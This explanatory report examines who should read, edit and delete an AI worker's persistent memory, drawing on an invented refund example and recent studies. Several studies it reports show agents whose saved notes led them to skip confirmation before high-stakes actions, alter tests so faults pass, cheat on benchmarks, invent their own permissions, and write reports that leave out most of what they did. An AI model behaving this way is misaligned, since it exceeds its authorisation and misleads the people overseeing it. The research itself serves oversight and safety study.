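# Who should be able to read, edit and delete an AI worker's persistent memory

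## What an AI worker's persistent memory is and who has a stake in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools, for example by searching a database, writing an email or issuing a payment. An *AI worker* is an agent that an organisation deploys in an ongoing role, with memory that lasts between sessions. The *employer* is the organisation that deploys the AI worker and is responsible for its work; the term implies nothing about legal employment. The *vendor* is the company that supplies the model or the platform that stores the memory.

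*Persistent memory* is information that is kept outside the model after a session ends and supplied to the agent in later sessions. It may hold a company's rules, the agent's own notes, a log of past cases or a procedure that worked last time. Ordinary business software now includes it. In *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, Dotson (2026) reported in December 2026 that Salesforce, a large seller of customer-service software, had added it. Because the stored text shapes what the agent does next, anyone who can edit it can change how the agent does its work. Several parties have a reason to want that ability or to keep others from having it.

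### Weights, context and memory

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Its *context* is the temporary text it receives for one step of work, such as instructions, the customer's latest message, or the result of a database search. On the AI company Anthropic's agent platform, each session begins with an empty context, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends unless a *memory store* holds it. A memory store is the files or database containing the persistent memory, and an *entry* is one item in it.

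Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the relation into two formulas. In words:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Here π is the model with its weights, R fetches entries, and U writes and tidies them. The formulas depend on each other because what the agent does determines what it stores, which in turn affects what it does. Du concludes that, in practice, one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

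The formulas also show why the subject is awkward, since a memory edit can change a worker's actions without retraining the model. *Retraining* means changing a model's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, by further training of the weights. This changes π, whereas a memory edit changes only π's input.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, thinks that even a very long context would not make separate memory unnecessary, because rereading a whole history at every step is wasteful, an agent may run for years, and models have done worse on very long inputs. Persistent memory also differs from a reference library that an agent only searches. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, reserve the term "agent memory" for a store that keeps changing with the agent's own experience.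 By that definition, a retail agent's notes on which products customers return broken are memory, while the product manual it searches is a library.

### An invented example

The following case is an invention. A retailer deploys an AI worker to handle refunds, and its memory store holds four entries.

| Entry | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Company rule | "Refund unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. Send anything above £200 to a manager." | The refunds manager wrote it |
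| (b) The agent's note | "Customers who get refunds rate the service higher." | The AI worker inferred it from past ratings |
| (c) Health detail | "This customer returned her order late because of a hospital stay for diabetes." | The AI worker saved it from a chat |
| (d) Oral instruction | "3 March, by phone: the regional manager said to refuse refunds on the cracked kettles until the supplier pays." | The AI worker saved it after the call |

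Some months later, customers with cracked kettles bring a claim against the retailer, and the regional manager denies having given the instruction.

### What the memory holds, and in what form

Researchers borrow their categories of memory from psychology. Episodic memory covers particular events, semantic memory covers facts, and procedural memory covers how to do things. DeChant contrasts remembering a trip to Paris, which is episodic, with knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which is semantic. Knowing how to ride a bicycle would be procedural. Entry (d) is episodic, entry (c) was originally episodic, and entry (b) is semantic. A saved script for checking a delivery date and issuing the payment would be procedural.

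Du gives the example of an agent that handles returns. Each request leaves an episodic record. After hundreds of requests, the agent may condense the pattern into a general rule, such as that customers whose goods arrived damaged within the past week qualify for a fast replacement, and apply it to new cases. Du presents this as the several kinds of memory working well together, but the agent is also writing company policy that nobody at the company has approved.

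The psychological categories don't show who wrote a memory, which an employer needs to know. Anthropic sorts memory by author in its coding agent, Claude Code. People write instruction files, and the agent separately writes four types of notes: on the user's role and preferences, on corrections it has received, on the project's deadlines and decisions, and on where to find outside information.

The form of the store determines what a person can do with its contents. Text files are the easiest to inspect, and anyone with access can open one and delete a line. However, *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that such files tend to accumulate old decisions, duplicates and guesses. A searchable database can handle millions of entries. Many of these databases find text by its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which works well for finding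 similar cases but badly for finding an exact order number. Graph databases store people and things as points and the relations between them as links, often with dates, so that the agent can tell who managed the refunds desk in March from who manages it now. The history can still be incomplete. AAIF cites a user's report that one such system, Graphiti, kept the dates of relations but could overwrite the attributes of the people and things they connect.

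### The life of an entry

The AI worker saves entry (b) after some weeks of refunds, when it compares outcomes with customer ratings. Du distinguishes three ways of deciding what an agent saves: a developer can fix rules in advance, the model can decide for itself by calling a "save" tool, or training can teach it a policy for saving. In Claude Code, the model decides by judging whether the information would help in a later conversation. In the refund case, nobody reviews the note before the worker stores it alongside the manager's rule.

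Good storage would attach *provenance* to each entry, meaning who or what wrote it, when, and from which source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, treats every stored item as evidence with an origin, a revision history and later effects. According to the survey, this is difficult because agents run better on short, adaptable memories, while accountability requires keeping all of that extra information.

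Next, the software periodically condenses older entries to save space. It may merge (b) with others into "generous handling pleases customers", dropping the ratings data. That sentence is a *derived copy*, meaning a summary, search index, backup or other item made from an entry, and it can outlast the entry itself. Condensing can also lose instructions. Du imagines an agent with 50 exchanges a day whose week of history is summarised three times. An instruction given once on the first day, never to call the live database directly, may survive the first round and be gone by the third. The figures are illustrative, but Du reports that operators of long-running chatbots and coding assistants have had the same problem.

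An entry has no effect until the software loads it into context. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes index, whichever is less, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. A note's position in the file can therefore decide whether it influences every conversation or has no effect. Suppose (b) is near the top and a customer asks to return a toaster on day 34. The AI worker reads (a) and (b) together and makes an exception.

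Then an analyst finds that (b) is misleading, because the customers who got refunds had simpler complaints to begin with. The refunds manager corrects the note, but the summary about generous handling stays as it was, since people who correct an entry rarely re-examine what was derived from it. When the manager later erases (b), the summary, the index and last night's backup may still keep its substance, and the toaster refund is not reversed.

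Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, sorted 435 research works by the stages of a memory entry's life that they address. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200. Checking an entry before it goes live appeared in 87, forgetting in 66, and undoing the consequences of a bad entry in 27. The last figure is generous, since it combines reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing a payment already made. These counts measure research attention, not what products can do. Engineers at the large vendors have begun to treat the stages as separate jobs. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, from October 2026, examines who decides on each operation and which component executes it.

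### Why a rule and an inference need different standing

In the memory store, (a) and (b) look alike because both are short declarative sentences about refunds. One is a rule set by a manager who had the right to set it, and the other is a guess from a correlation. AAIF warns that an agent's observation can acquire more authority than it deserves simply because it is stored in the same place as an approved instruction.

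In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory entries imply more authority than their source allows. From 50 service dialogues, 40 of them with airlines and retailers, they built 350 pairs. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or rule directly. In the other, the same content comes only from a third party, a tool or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. They then ran seven memory-writing methods on each of seven models to turn the dialogues into entries. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries implied more authority than their source allowed, and the remaining combination stored none of the unapproved claims.

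On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of the unapproved claims, kept 8.2% marked as unapproved and stored 17.8% as if they had been approved. So about two-thirds of the unapproved claims that got into memory were stored with the wrong status.

Promotion affected how models acted on later tasks. When Zhan and colleagues gave models a later task along with entries stripped of their source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4% of the matching cases, so they could not tell the two apart. Leaving the source in the wording ("a third party reported that...") reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Separate labels worked far better. Entries labelled "authorised" could support a user's facts, decisions or instructions, "attested" entries recorded what a trusted source had asserted, and "unendorsed" entries were background that could not by itself justify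 a protected action. With correct labels, the rate of forbidden actions fell to 5.8%, and to 2.7% when the wording also named the source. In a full run where a model assigned the labels itself, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

A retailer could not use the scheme unchanged, because the benchmark treats anything the user states directly as authorised, and the user at a refunds desk is often a customer. A customer's statement should be enough to set her delivery address, but not the refund limit. Zhan and colleagues allow for this by describing the labels as the output of a policy that each deployment sets, and authority as specific to a use.

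Sorting entries by status need not make the memory less useful. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that separates verbatim evidence, search cues and claims, and requires every claim to point to the words supporting it. On a test of long conversations, it averaged 48.3 points, compared with 40.7 for the best competing system. However, the test measured whether questions were answered correctly and did not cover permission to act.

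An entry's authority also doesn't depend on whether it is correct. Even if entry (b) is right and the 30-day rule in (a) is foolish, the AI worker may bring (b) to the manager's attention but should not act on it as though the manager had agreed. Labelling an entry a "rule" doesn't guarantee that the AI worker will follow it, either. Claude Code loads both people's instructions and the agent's notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so a retailer that can never tolerate an unapproved refund above £200 should build the limit into the payment system.

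### Six axes for describing an entry

Ding and colleagues propose six axes for describing any piece of stored state. Their "state" includes permissions, passwords, open tasks and the conditions that trigger an action, as well as memory in the everyday sense.

| Axis | What it asks | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the entry to influence an action? | The manager's office stands behind (a), and nothing of the kind behind (b) |
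| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and periods does it cover? | (c) bears on one customer's late return |
| Mutability | Can anyone revise, replace or lock it, or does it fade? | (a) should change with policy; (d) should stay as first written |
| Provenance | Which source, time and rewriting produced it? | (d) is weak evidence without the caller, the date and the words |
| Recoverability | Can anyone undo what followed from it? | Someone would have to find the refunds that (b) tipped |
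| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | (a) is policy; (b) is at most evidence |

Ding and colleagues admit that the axes overlap. For instance, provenance is often the basis for authority. Of the 435 works they reviewed, 160 dealt with mutability and only 72 with authority, though most disputes over an AI worker's memory will be about authority.

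### The parties

DeChant proposes four principles for agent memory. Users should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them. This is clear enough when one person owns one agent, but at the refunds desk "the user" is several people with opposed interests.

The employer answers for every refund and wants errors corrected quickly, but it also has a motive to delete entry (d). Human colleagues and customers use the agent and add to its memory by talking to it, often without knowing what it has saved. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether a colleague could secretly add a line about someone's preferences, and how that person would find out. The memory also describes people, some of whom may never have dealt with the agent. They can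 be vulnerable, like the customer in (c), or powerful, like the regional manager in (d).

The vendor often runs the machines that store the memory, and its terms can determine how long old versions are kept. Auditors and courts get involved later and need records that others might prefer not to keep. They depend on an *audit trail*, a record of each time the memory is read or changed, which whoever read or changed it cannot alter. But Frazier and Joseph point out that the longer memories are kept, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them.

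The last stakeholder is the AI worker, which writes three of the four entries and relies on all of them. That gives it a practical stake whether or not it has interests of its own.

### Four powers

*Reading* means seeing an entry and, in a fuller sense, its history and when the agent used it. *Editing* means adding, rewording, merging or relabeling entries. Moving (b) from the notes to the approved rules is an edit even if its wording stays the same. *Deleting* means removing an entry, and its effect depends on whether the derived copies are removed too. *Redacting* is narrower. It removes the content of an old version but keeps the record that the version existed and who changed it.

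Someone with the power to *decide what must be kept* can stop other people from deleting it. An organisation uses this power in advance through a *retention schedule*, a rule that sets how long each kind of record is kept and when someone may destroy it. A *legal hold* suspends deletion because the material may be needed in a dispute, as (d) would be in the kettle claim.

No party needs all four powers over every entry. The customer in (c) has good reason to read the line about her diabetes and have it deleted, but no claim to edit the refund rule. The regional manager could fairly add his own account beside (d). But granting one power can in effect grant another. A manager who may edit (d) but not delete it can still replace its text with a blank line.

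## How much memory changes what the worker does

Control over an AI worker's memory matters only as far as the stored text changes what the worker does. A worker can clearly use a saved fact, such as a delivery address. It is less obvious whether stored text might also change a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or asking before an irreversible step, while the model's weights stay the same. To test this, an experimenter has to compare the same model with and without the memory, on tasks unlike the ones that produced the memory.

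### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies and reads them before new tasks. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the agent worked through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from software projects. The researchers then gave it requests from the RedCode-Gen benchmark for harmful programs, once without the strategies and once with them in context.

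Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies and the same weights, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

The experiment tested one agent on one model and compared having strategies only with having none, so it can't show whether the advice itself weakened the refusals or whether any long block of coding text would have done so. Part of the effect comes from how the model treats the text. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of those lost, and attack success fell to 13.1%.

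### The refund shortcut

Shao and colleagues also describe a service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested because refunds have coincided with good ratings, the same shortcut as in entry (b) of the refund example.

To test such shortcuts, they wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback they received, then a new request for which the action with the best record was the wrong one. In one medical case, the model offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. They tested seven models, and both a model and a human judged the answers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, no model chose it in any case.

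The histories therefore changed the models' answers, since every model could answer properly without them. But the researchers wrote those histories to make a bad action look successful, so the 60% measures how easily such a record sways a model, not how often a working agent builds one up. The "for reference only" instruction helped here too, lowering the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

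A simulation came closer to ordinary use. An agent on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service and saved its own experience, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings. The same researchers also tracked models that trained their own weights, and found that safety declined gradually.

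With only ten test requests, each one moves the score by ten points, so the exact shape of the collapse means little. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a problem for an employer that inspects its worker on a schedule, because a single well-rated exception between inspections could make the refunds worker pass one and fail the next.

### Current models and harmless requests

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and let them write their own memories. In the main experiment, a user gives the agent one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user replies that it doesn't need to keep asking. The agent finishes the chore and writes itself a note.

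In a new session, the software loads the note and the agent gets one of 200 high-stakes tasks. In each task, checking the records reveals a reason to ask the user before acting. For example, a batch of disability assessments marks a blind claimant's status as unconfirmed because the office sent its request for evidence in a format he couldn't read. Acting without asking counts as unsafe. In the two controls, the agent had either no memory or the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of the note. The 100 coding tasks gave similar results to the 100 everyday tasks, for which these are the unsafe rates.

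| Claude model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can generalise too far. It can write a memory that covers more situations than the original exchange justifies, or it can read a memory and apply it outside its stated scope. A transcript only records what happened, so any harm it causes comes from how the agent reads it.

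Both faults occurred. A model acting as judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But a note's breadth did not reliably predict whether it would lead to unsafe actions. Notes rated as fairly narrow still led to them in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. A manager who reads the worker's notes and finds them reasonable therefore knows less than it seems about what the worker will do.

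At the refunds desk, the risk is that a note in the worker's memory will undermine the £200 limit in entry (a). A supervisor who approves a £12 refund and says "no need to check with me" has said nothing about a £900 refund, but the worker's note may not record that the remark was about a small one.

Other tests in the same paper cast doubt on the table's suggestion that newer models are growing out of the problem. In one, users described a setback, such as a failed exam, that happened because earlier feedback had missed errors, and the agents saved notes about it. Fable 5 then reported flaws in 53.9% of 40 sound arguments, although no model had done so in more than 4% without memory. In another, agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated software tests before attempting ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate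 rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. Saved notes can therefore distort how a model judges someone's work even if the model still asks permission reliably.

Nearly all the models tested come from one company, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the same procedures and its notes also made unsafe actions more common. The researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects, and the software always loaded the note. The percentages are therefore best read as the effect of a note that has already been loaded.

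### Does harmless work make agents worse in general?

A benchmark called Trust-Memevo addresses this more directly, because its agents build their memories from ordinary tasks that nobody chose for their side effects. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, gave agents a stream of problems in science, mathematics, tool use or code. Each agent started with an empty memory and learned only whether its answers were right. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate questions about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, as far as each applied to the field. The score is the share of questions on which it behaved acceptably. ReasoningBank, an existing memory method, gave these scores before and after the full stream:

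| Field | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2% to 79.9% | 81.3% to 79.8% |
| Mathematics | 55.0% to 50.7% | 69.0% to 67.3% |
| Tool use | 77.5% to 76.2% | 75.8% to 58.1% |
| Code | 46.2% to 39.5% | 84.6% to 84.4% |

All eight scores fell, but most of them only slightly. Other memory methods had more mixed results. One, called DC, raised the science score by about six points on Qwen3-32B and nearly seven on GPT-5.2. Cheng and colleagues describe the falls as a tradeoff for greater ability, but that doesn't fit the largest fall, because on GPT-5.2 ReasoningBank also made the agent slightly worse at the tool tasks. Its accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 48.6% without memory.

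Their remedy, TAME, attaches two things to each entry: a written warning about possible risks, and a usefulness score Q that starts at 0.5. After each task, a second component estimates how much the entry contributed (c, from 0 to 1), and the score changes by this rule:

new Q = Q + 0.2 × c × (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. With full credit for two successes in a row, an entry rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.68. In the experiments, success meant a correct answer. If the retailer defined it as a high customer rating, entry (b) would rise the same way, and only the written warning would count against it. TAME scored higher than ReasoningBank in most comparisons after the full stream, but its tool-use score on GPT-5.2 still fell from 76.2% to 72.8%. Without either the warnings or the contribution estimates, the final science score was only half a point lower.

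In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for failures instead of averaging over ordinary work. They gave a personal assistant tasks it could learn from, then compared it with a copy that could not update itself. The learning assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, partly because the search looked for tests that the copy passed. Across all the candidate tests the search produced, the learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). This comparison is also biased against the learning assistants, because the software kept revising the tasks to make them fail.

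The learning agents that could change only how they kept, fetched and condensed memories failed 89 of their 240 tests, often because an update had lost the information about when or where something applied. Entry (c), the customer's diabetes, could lose its connection to the late return it explains and end up in a message to a courier. But Das and colleagues also found that learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, so an employer has a reason to accept some of the risk.

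*MemEvoBench* (2026), another benchmark, used a constructed memory of the kind that bad experience would leave behind. Removing that memory made attacks succeed much less often.

Models don't always follow what is in memory, however. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested four small models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with an outdated fact in memory. When an authoritative tool gave the current value, the smallest model still answered with the old one 19% of the time, and the three larger ones never did. When the models would have had to guess without memory, all four repeated the outdated value at least 92% of the time. The paper tested facts rather than dispositions, which may be harder to correct. The refunds worker can check a delivery date against the order system, but it has no system that would show that generosity is the wrong lesson to draw from customer ratings.

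### Drift through rewriting

An agent's memory can change because the agent learned something or because the software keeps rewriting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In semantic drift, repeated summarising alters a fact. In procedural drift, an agent reinforces a poor way of doing a task until it becomes a habit. In goal drift, accumulated biases move the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions.

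Their example of semantic drift is a user who likes mildly spicy food. The first rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food" and a later one to "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli. Each step looks like a fair paraphrase of the one before. Entry (d) could drift in the same way. The caller said to refuse refunds on the cracked kettles *until the supplier pays*, and a summary that drops the last four words would make a temporary refusal permanent.

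Lam and colleagues measure this drift as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where M is the current memory, K is the true record, E turns each into an embedding, and sim is the similarity of the two embeddings. They then argue that if each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the drift after T rewritings can reach T × ε. If the software checks the memory against an unalterable log of the original events every N rewritings, the drift stays near N × ε, however long the agent runs. With ε at 0.01, a hundred rewritings could produce a drift of 1.0, and a check after every tenth would hold it to about 0.1.

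The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each check brings the memory back close to the truth, which is difficult to do. Embeddings are also a doubtful measure of what matters here. "Ask a manager before refunding" and "tell a manager after refunding" are close in wording and subject, but only the first leaves the decision to the manager. The framework is a proposal whose hypotheses have not been tested, but it does show that a correction needs the original words. Once someone has deleted the record of the phone call, nobody can check the summary of (d) against it.

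### What an incomplete undo leaves behind

If memory can change a worker's conduct, an employer will want to know whether the change can be undone. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a partial reversal on an agent running gpt-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive, let the agent accumulate memories under the new description, and then restored the original while keeping the memories.

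The test was five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 with the original description and no memory, and 7.0 with the edited description and its memories. After the restoration it was 5.4. Tallam expresses the remaining change as a fraction of the total change:

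(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

A score of 0 would mean a full return and 1 would mean no return, so about two-thirds of the change remained. Anyone who checked only the self-description would have thought the agent was careful again.

This is only a demonstration, since it used five tasks, one model family and a model as judge. The content of the memories is a bigger problem. They came from user messages that asked for speed and few caveats, including one saying that momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that still answers briskly after reading those messages may simply be respecting a request. Tallam didn't test the agent with the same messages under its original description, so the experiment can't show that the temporary edit had a lasting effect of its own.

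The paper's May 2026 version also reports a second experiment with a nearly entirely different setup. It uses gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks, and a fixed memory of 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam measured how far each answer had moved from the original agent's answer to the same task, by embedding and by counting changed characters, rather than using a model as judge. After the restoration, the embedding ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. These ratios don't confirm the 0.68 figure, because they measure something else and aren't comparable with it.

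The raw distances also weaken them. On gpt-4o-mini, the answers moved 0.153 with the edited description and no memory, and 0.149 with the original description restored and the memory kept. On Claude Haiku, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. So a memory of fifty irrelevant questions and answers moved the answers about as far as the edit had. Tallam accepts that any added text might do this, and concludes that something persists after the visible restoration but that the pilot doesn't establish memory as the cause.

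A condition that restores the description and also clears the memory would help to separate the two. The May version includes this condition in a planned study of 2,700 answers, which also includes a dose of meaningless filler text, but it reports no results. Part of the outcome is already known, because the models keep nothing between calls. An agent with its old description and an empty memory receives the same input it started with, so it will behave as it did at first, apart from random variation. Memory edits differ from changes to the weights in this respect, which bears on whether they can count as retraining. Resetting the agent helps the retailer only if someone can find every text that changed, including the summary that remained after entry (b) was gone, and is willing to lose any useful material removed along with it.

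### Measuring the effect of one edit

Suppose the refunds manager deletes (b) and wants to know whether the worker has improved. Comparing test results from before and after the deletion can mislead, as Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*. They studied software that repeatedly tests a memory system, revises it, and keeps the revisions that raise the score. When they retested an unchanged system, about 3% of the outcomes flipped between right and wrong under one way of scoring, and about 10% did when a model judged the answers. Most of the flips happened because the model worded its answer differently the second time. Depending on the method, between 50% and 96% of the accepted improvements were no larger than this noise.

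Revisions also broke answers that had been correct. In two of the methods, 17 of the 28 revisions aimed at the main source of failures raised the score, compared with 1 of the 42 aimed elsewhere. But the well-aimed revisions broke no fewer correct answers than the others, largely because they changed parts that every question shared, such as the instructions for answering. When Fang and colleagues tested each revision more than once and kept it only if its lasting repairs outnumbered the answers it broke, accuracy on new questions rose by about 3 to 5 points.

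Their revisions changed shared settings and prompts, so they are more like changing entry (a), which applies to every refund, than removing one customer's details in (c). For either edit, the manager would need to run the worker several times with the old memory and several times with the new, on refunds the edit should affect and on refunds it shouldn't. The toaster returned on day 34 belongs in the first group, and an unopened kettle returned on day 10 belongs in the second.

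## Reading the memory: what it reveals and who should see it

Reading the memory store is quicker than running the refunds worker repeatedly with and without an entry, and nobody has to suspect the entry first. A manager can open the file, see "Customers who get refunds rate the service higher", and ask why the worker is relying on it. But the file also records a customer's hospital stay and a manager's phone call, so the case for letting anyone read it depends on how much it reveals about the worker.

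### The case for reading

DeChant expects memory to help with monitoring, control and explanation. Agents will increasingly work where nobody can watch everything they do, such as running a power grid or advising patients, so their overseers will have to rely on a record. Memory could be a more usable record than a plain activity log. An authority with access to it could also check that an agent is keeping within agreed limits. One of DeChant's examples is a government checking that an exported system is still in civilian use. Memory could also help explain an agent's actions, because nobody can work out why an agent acted without first knowing what it did.

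The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The store records what the worker did and what it learned.
2. People can understand the record.
3. The record predicts what the worker will do, or at least explains what it did.
4. The people who answer for the worker should therefore be able to read it.

Two of DeChant's principles are meant to make this possible. One is that memories should be *interpretable*. Words, pictures and video are directly interpretable. A compressed memory can be indirectly interpretable if the system can summarize it accurately and answer questions from it, such as whether the agent has ever done a certain thing or what was different this time. DeChant suggests training systems to write safety summaries that report only potentially dangerous actions.

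The other principle is that memories should be *detachable*, meaning that people can separate them cleanly from the rest of the system. DeChant wants this mainly so that users can add and delete memories, but it also helps people who need to inspect them. An auditor can copy a detachable store, study it away from the live worker, and run the same model without it. DeChant accepts that this may make the agent less capable. Human memories of an event are spread over many regions of the brain, and an agent with detachable memories may not be able to use them in all the ways people use theirs.

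### What gets into the store

Memory systems miss much of what they are supposed to record. In *HaluMem* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues fed long artificial conversations to several systems and compared what each stored with a list of about 15,000 items it should have stored. Of the five systems that allowed this comparison, four stored fewer than 60% of the items. In all five, less than 62% of what they stored was accurate. When a fact changed, most systems missed more than half the updates. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalled that a friend called Mark had supported the user. The user replied that it was Joseph, but the system stored Mark.

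That test covered facts about users. The closest evidence on agents' accounts of their own work is *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compared the final message each agent wrote to its developer with the log of its actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The reports were no thinner in sessions that a person later had to correct, so a thin report isn't a warning sign. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan.

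These were end-of-task reports, not stored memories, and a developer doesn't want a list of every file the agent opened. But an agent that saves notes on its work is also summarising its own actions. Someone who needs to know which refunds the worker issued should check the payment log, because the payment software records every refund and the worker doesn't choose what to include.

A store can also contain permissions that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment that fed an agent's action log back into the history from which a model writes its memory. The model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while legitimate ones fell by 14.3 points. At the refunds desk, a log line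 reading "refunded £240" could become a note that the worker may refund £240. An overseer reading it would think a manager had raised the £200 limit.

### What a reader can follow

Some memory is stored as numerical representations rather than text. *NextMem* (2026) describes a system that stores facts this way, designed so that software can turn them back into the original wording. This is an example of DeChant's indirect interpretability, and the reader has to rely on that software.

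Information held in a model's weights is harder still to inspect, since nobody can open the weights and look up a fact. Some products store information there as well as in readable text. Chen and colleagues list one, MemOS, that manages weights, the model's internal activations and text. It stored the most items in their test. An employer that inspected only the text in such a system could wrongly believe it had seen everything.

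A more ordinary problem with plain text is that people often don't read it. For *MemoSync* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Eleven said that as their instruction files grew, they rarely read them in full and could not confirm which rules the agent had followed. The researchers then built an interface in which the agent proposes entries for approval and reports which ones it is using. In a test with 132 people working on programming projects, those who had the interface did better work than those who had automatic memory or a plain text file, and on average they had the most accurate idea of what the agent remembered. They did more checking but didn't report a heavier workload.

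So a good display helps people know what is in the store. The study didn't test whether they could tell which entries would cause trouble, and it relied on the agent to report which entries it was using. Hu and colleagues also note that even where memory is readable text, users and developers lack tools to trace which entries the software fetched, how those entries influenced the answer, and whether the agent misused them.

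### Foreseeing conduct from an entry

Tallam notes that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. A second experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. It used the agents that had spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests. The code in those sessions was correct and locked, so updating the test was the right repair, and the agents often saved a note saying so. The researchers then gave them 50 cases in which the locked code was broken and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

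In 82.3% of runs with its own note loaded, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3.2% of runs without memory. Claude Fable 5 did so in 5.3% of runs with a note and never without one, although its safety filter cut short many of its sessions. An inspector who read such a note beforehand would have found an accurate description of sound work.

Few studies have tested whether a reader can identify harmful entries in advance, and most of those use a model as the reader. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) began by determining which entries actually changed an agent's behaviour. They stopped the agent just before an action, rewrote one of its four retrieved entries to remove anything suspect, let the agent continue, and compared the outcome with that of a run using the original entry. They did this three times per entry and took the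 majority result. An entry counted as harmful if rewriting it changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy breach, or allowed a failed task to succeed.

They then asked three leading general models to pick out those entries using the information available before the action. They also trained a smaller model to do the same, using the results of these replays. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each detector set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless entries.

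| Benchmark | Entries that were harmful | Best general model caught | Trained detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53% | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56% | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 40% | 55% |

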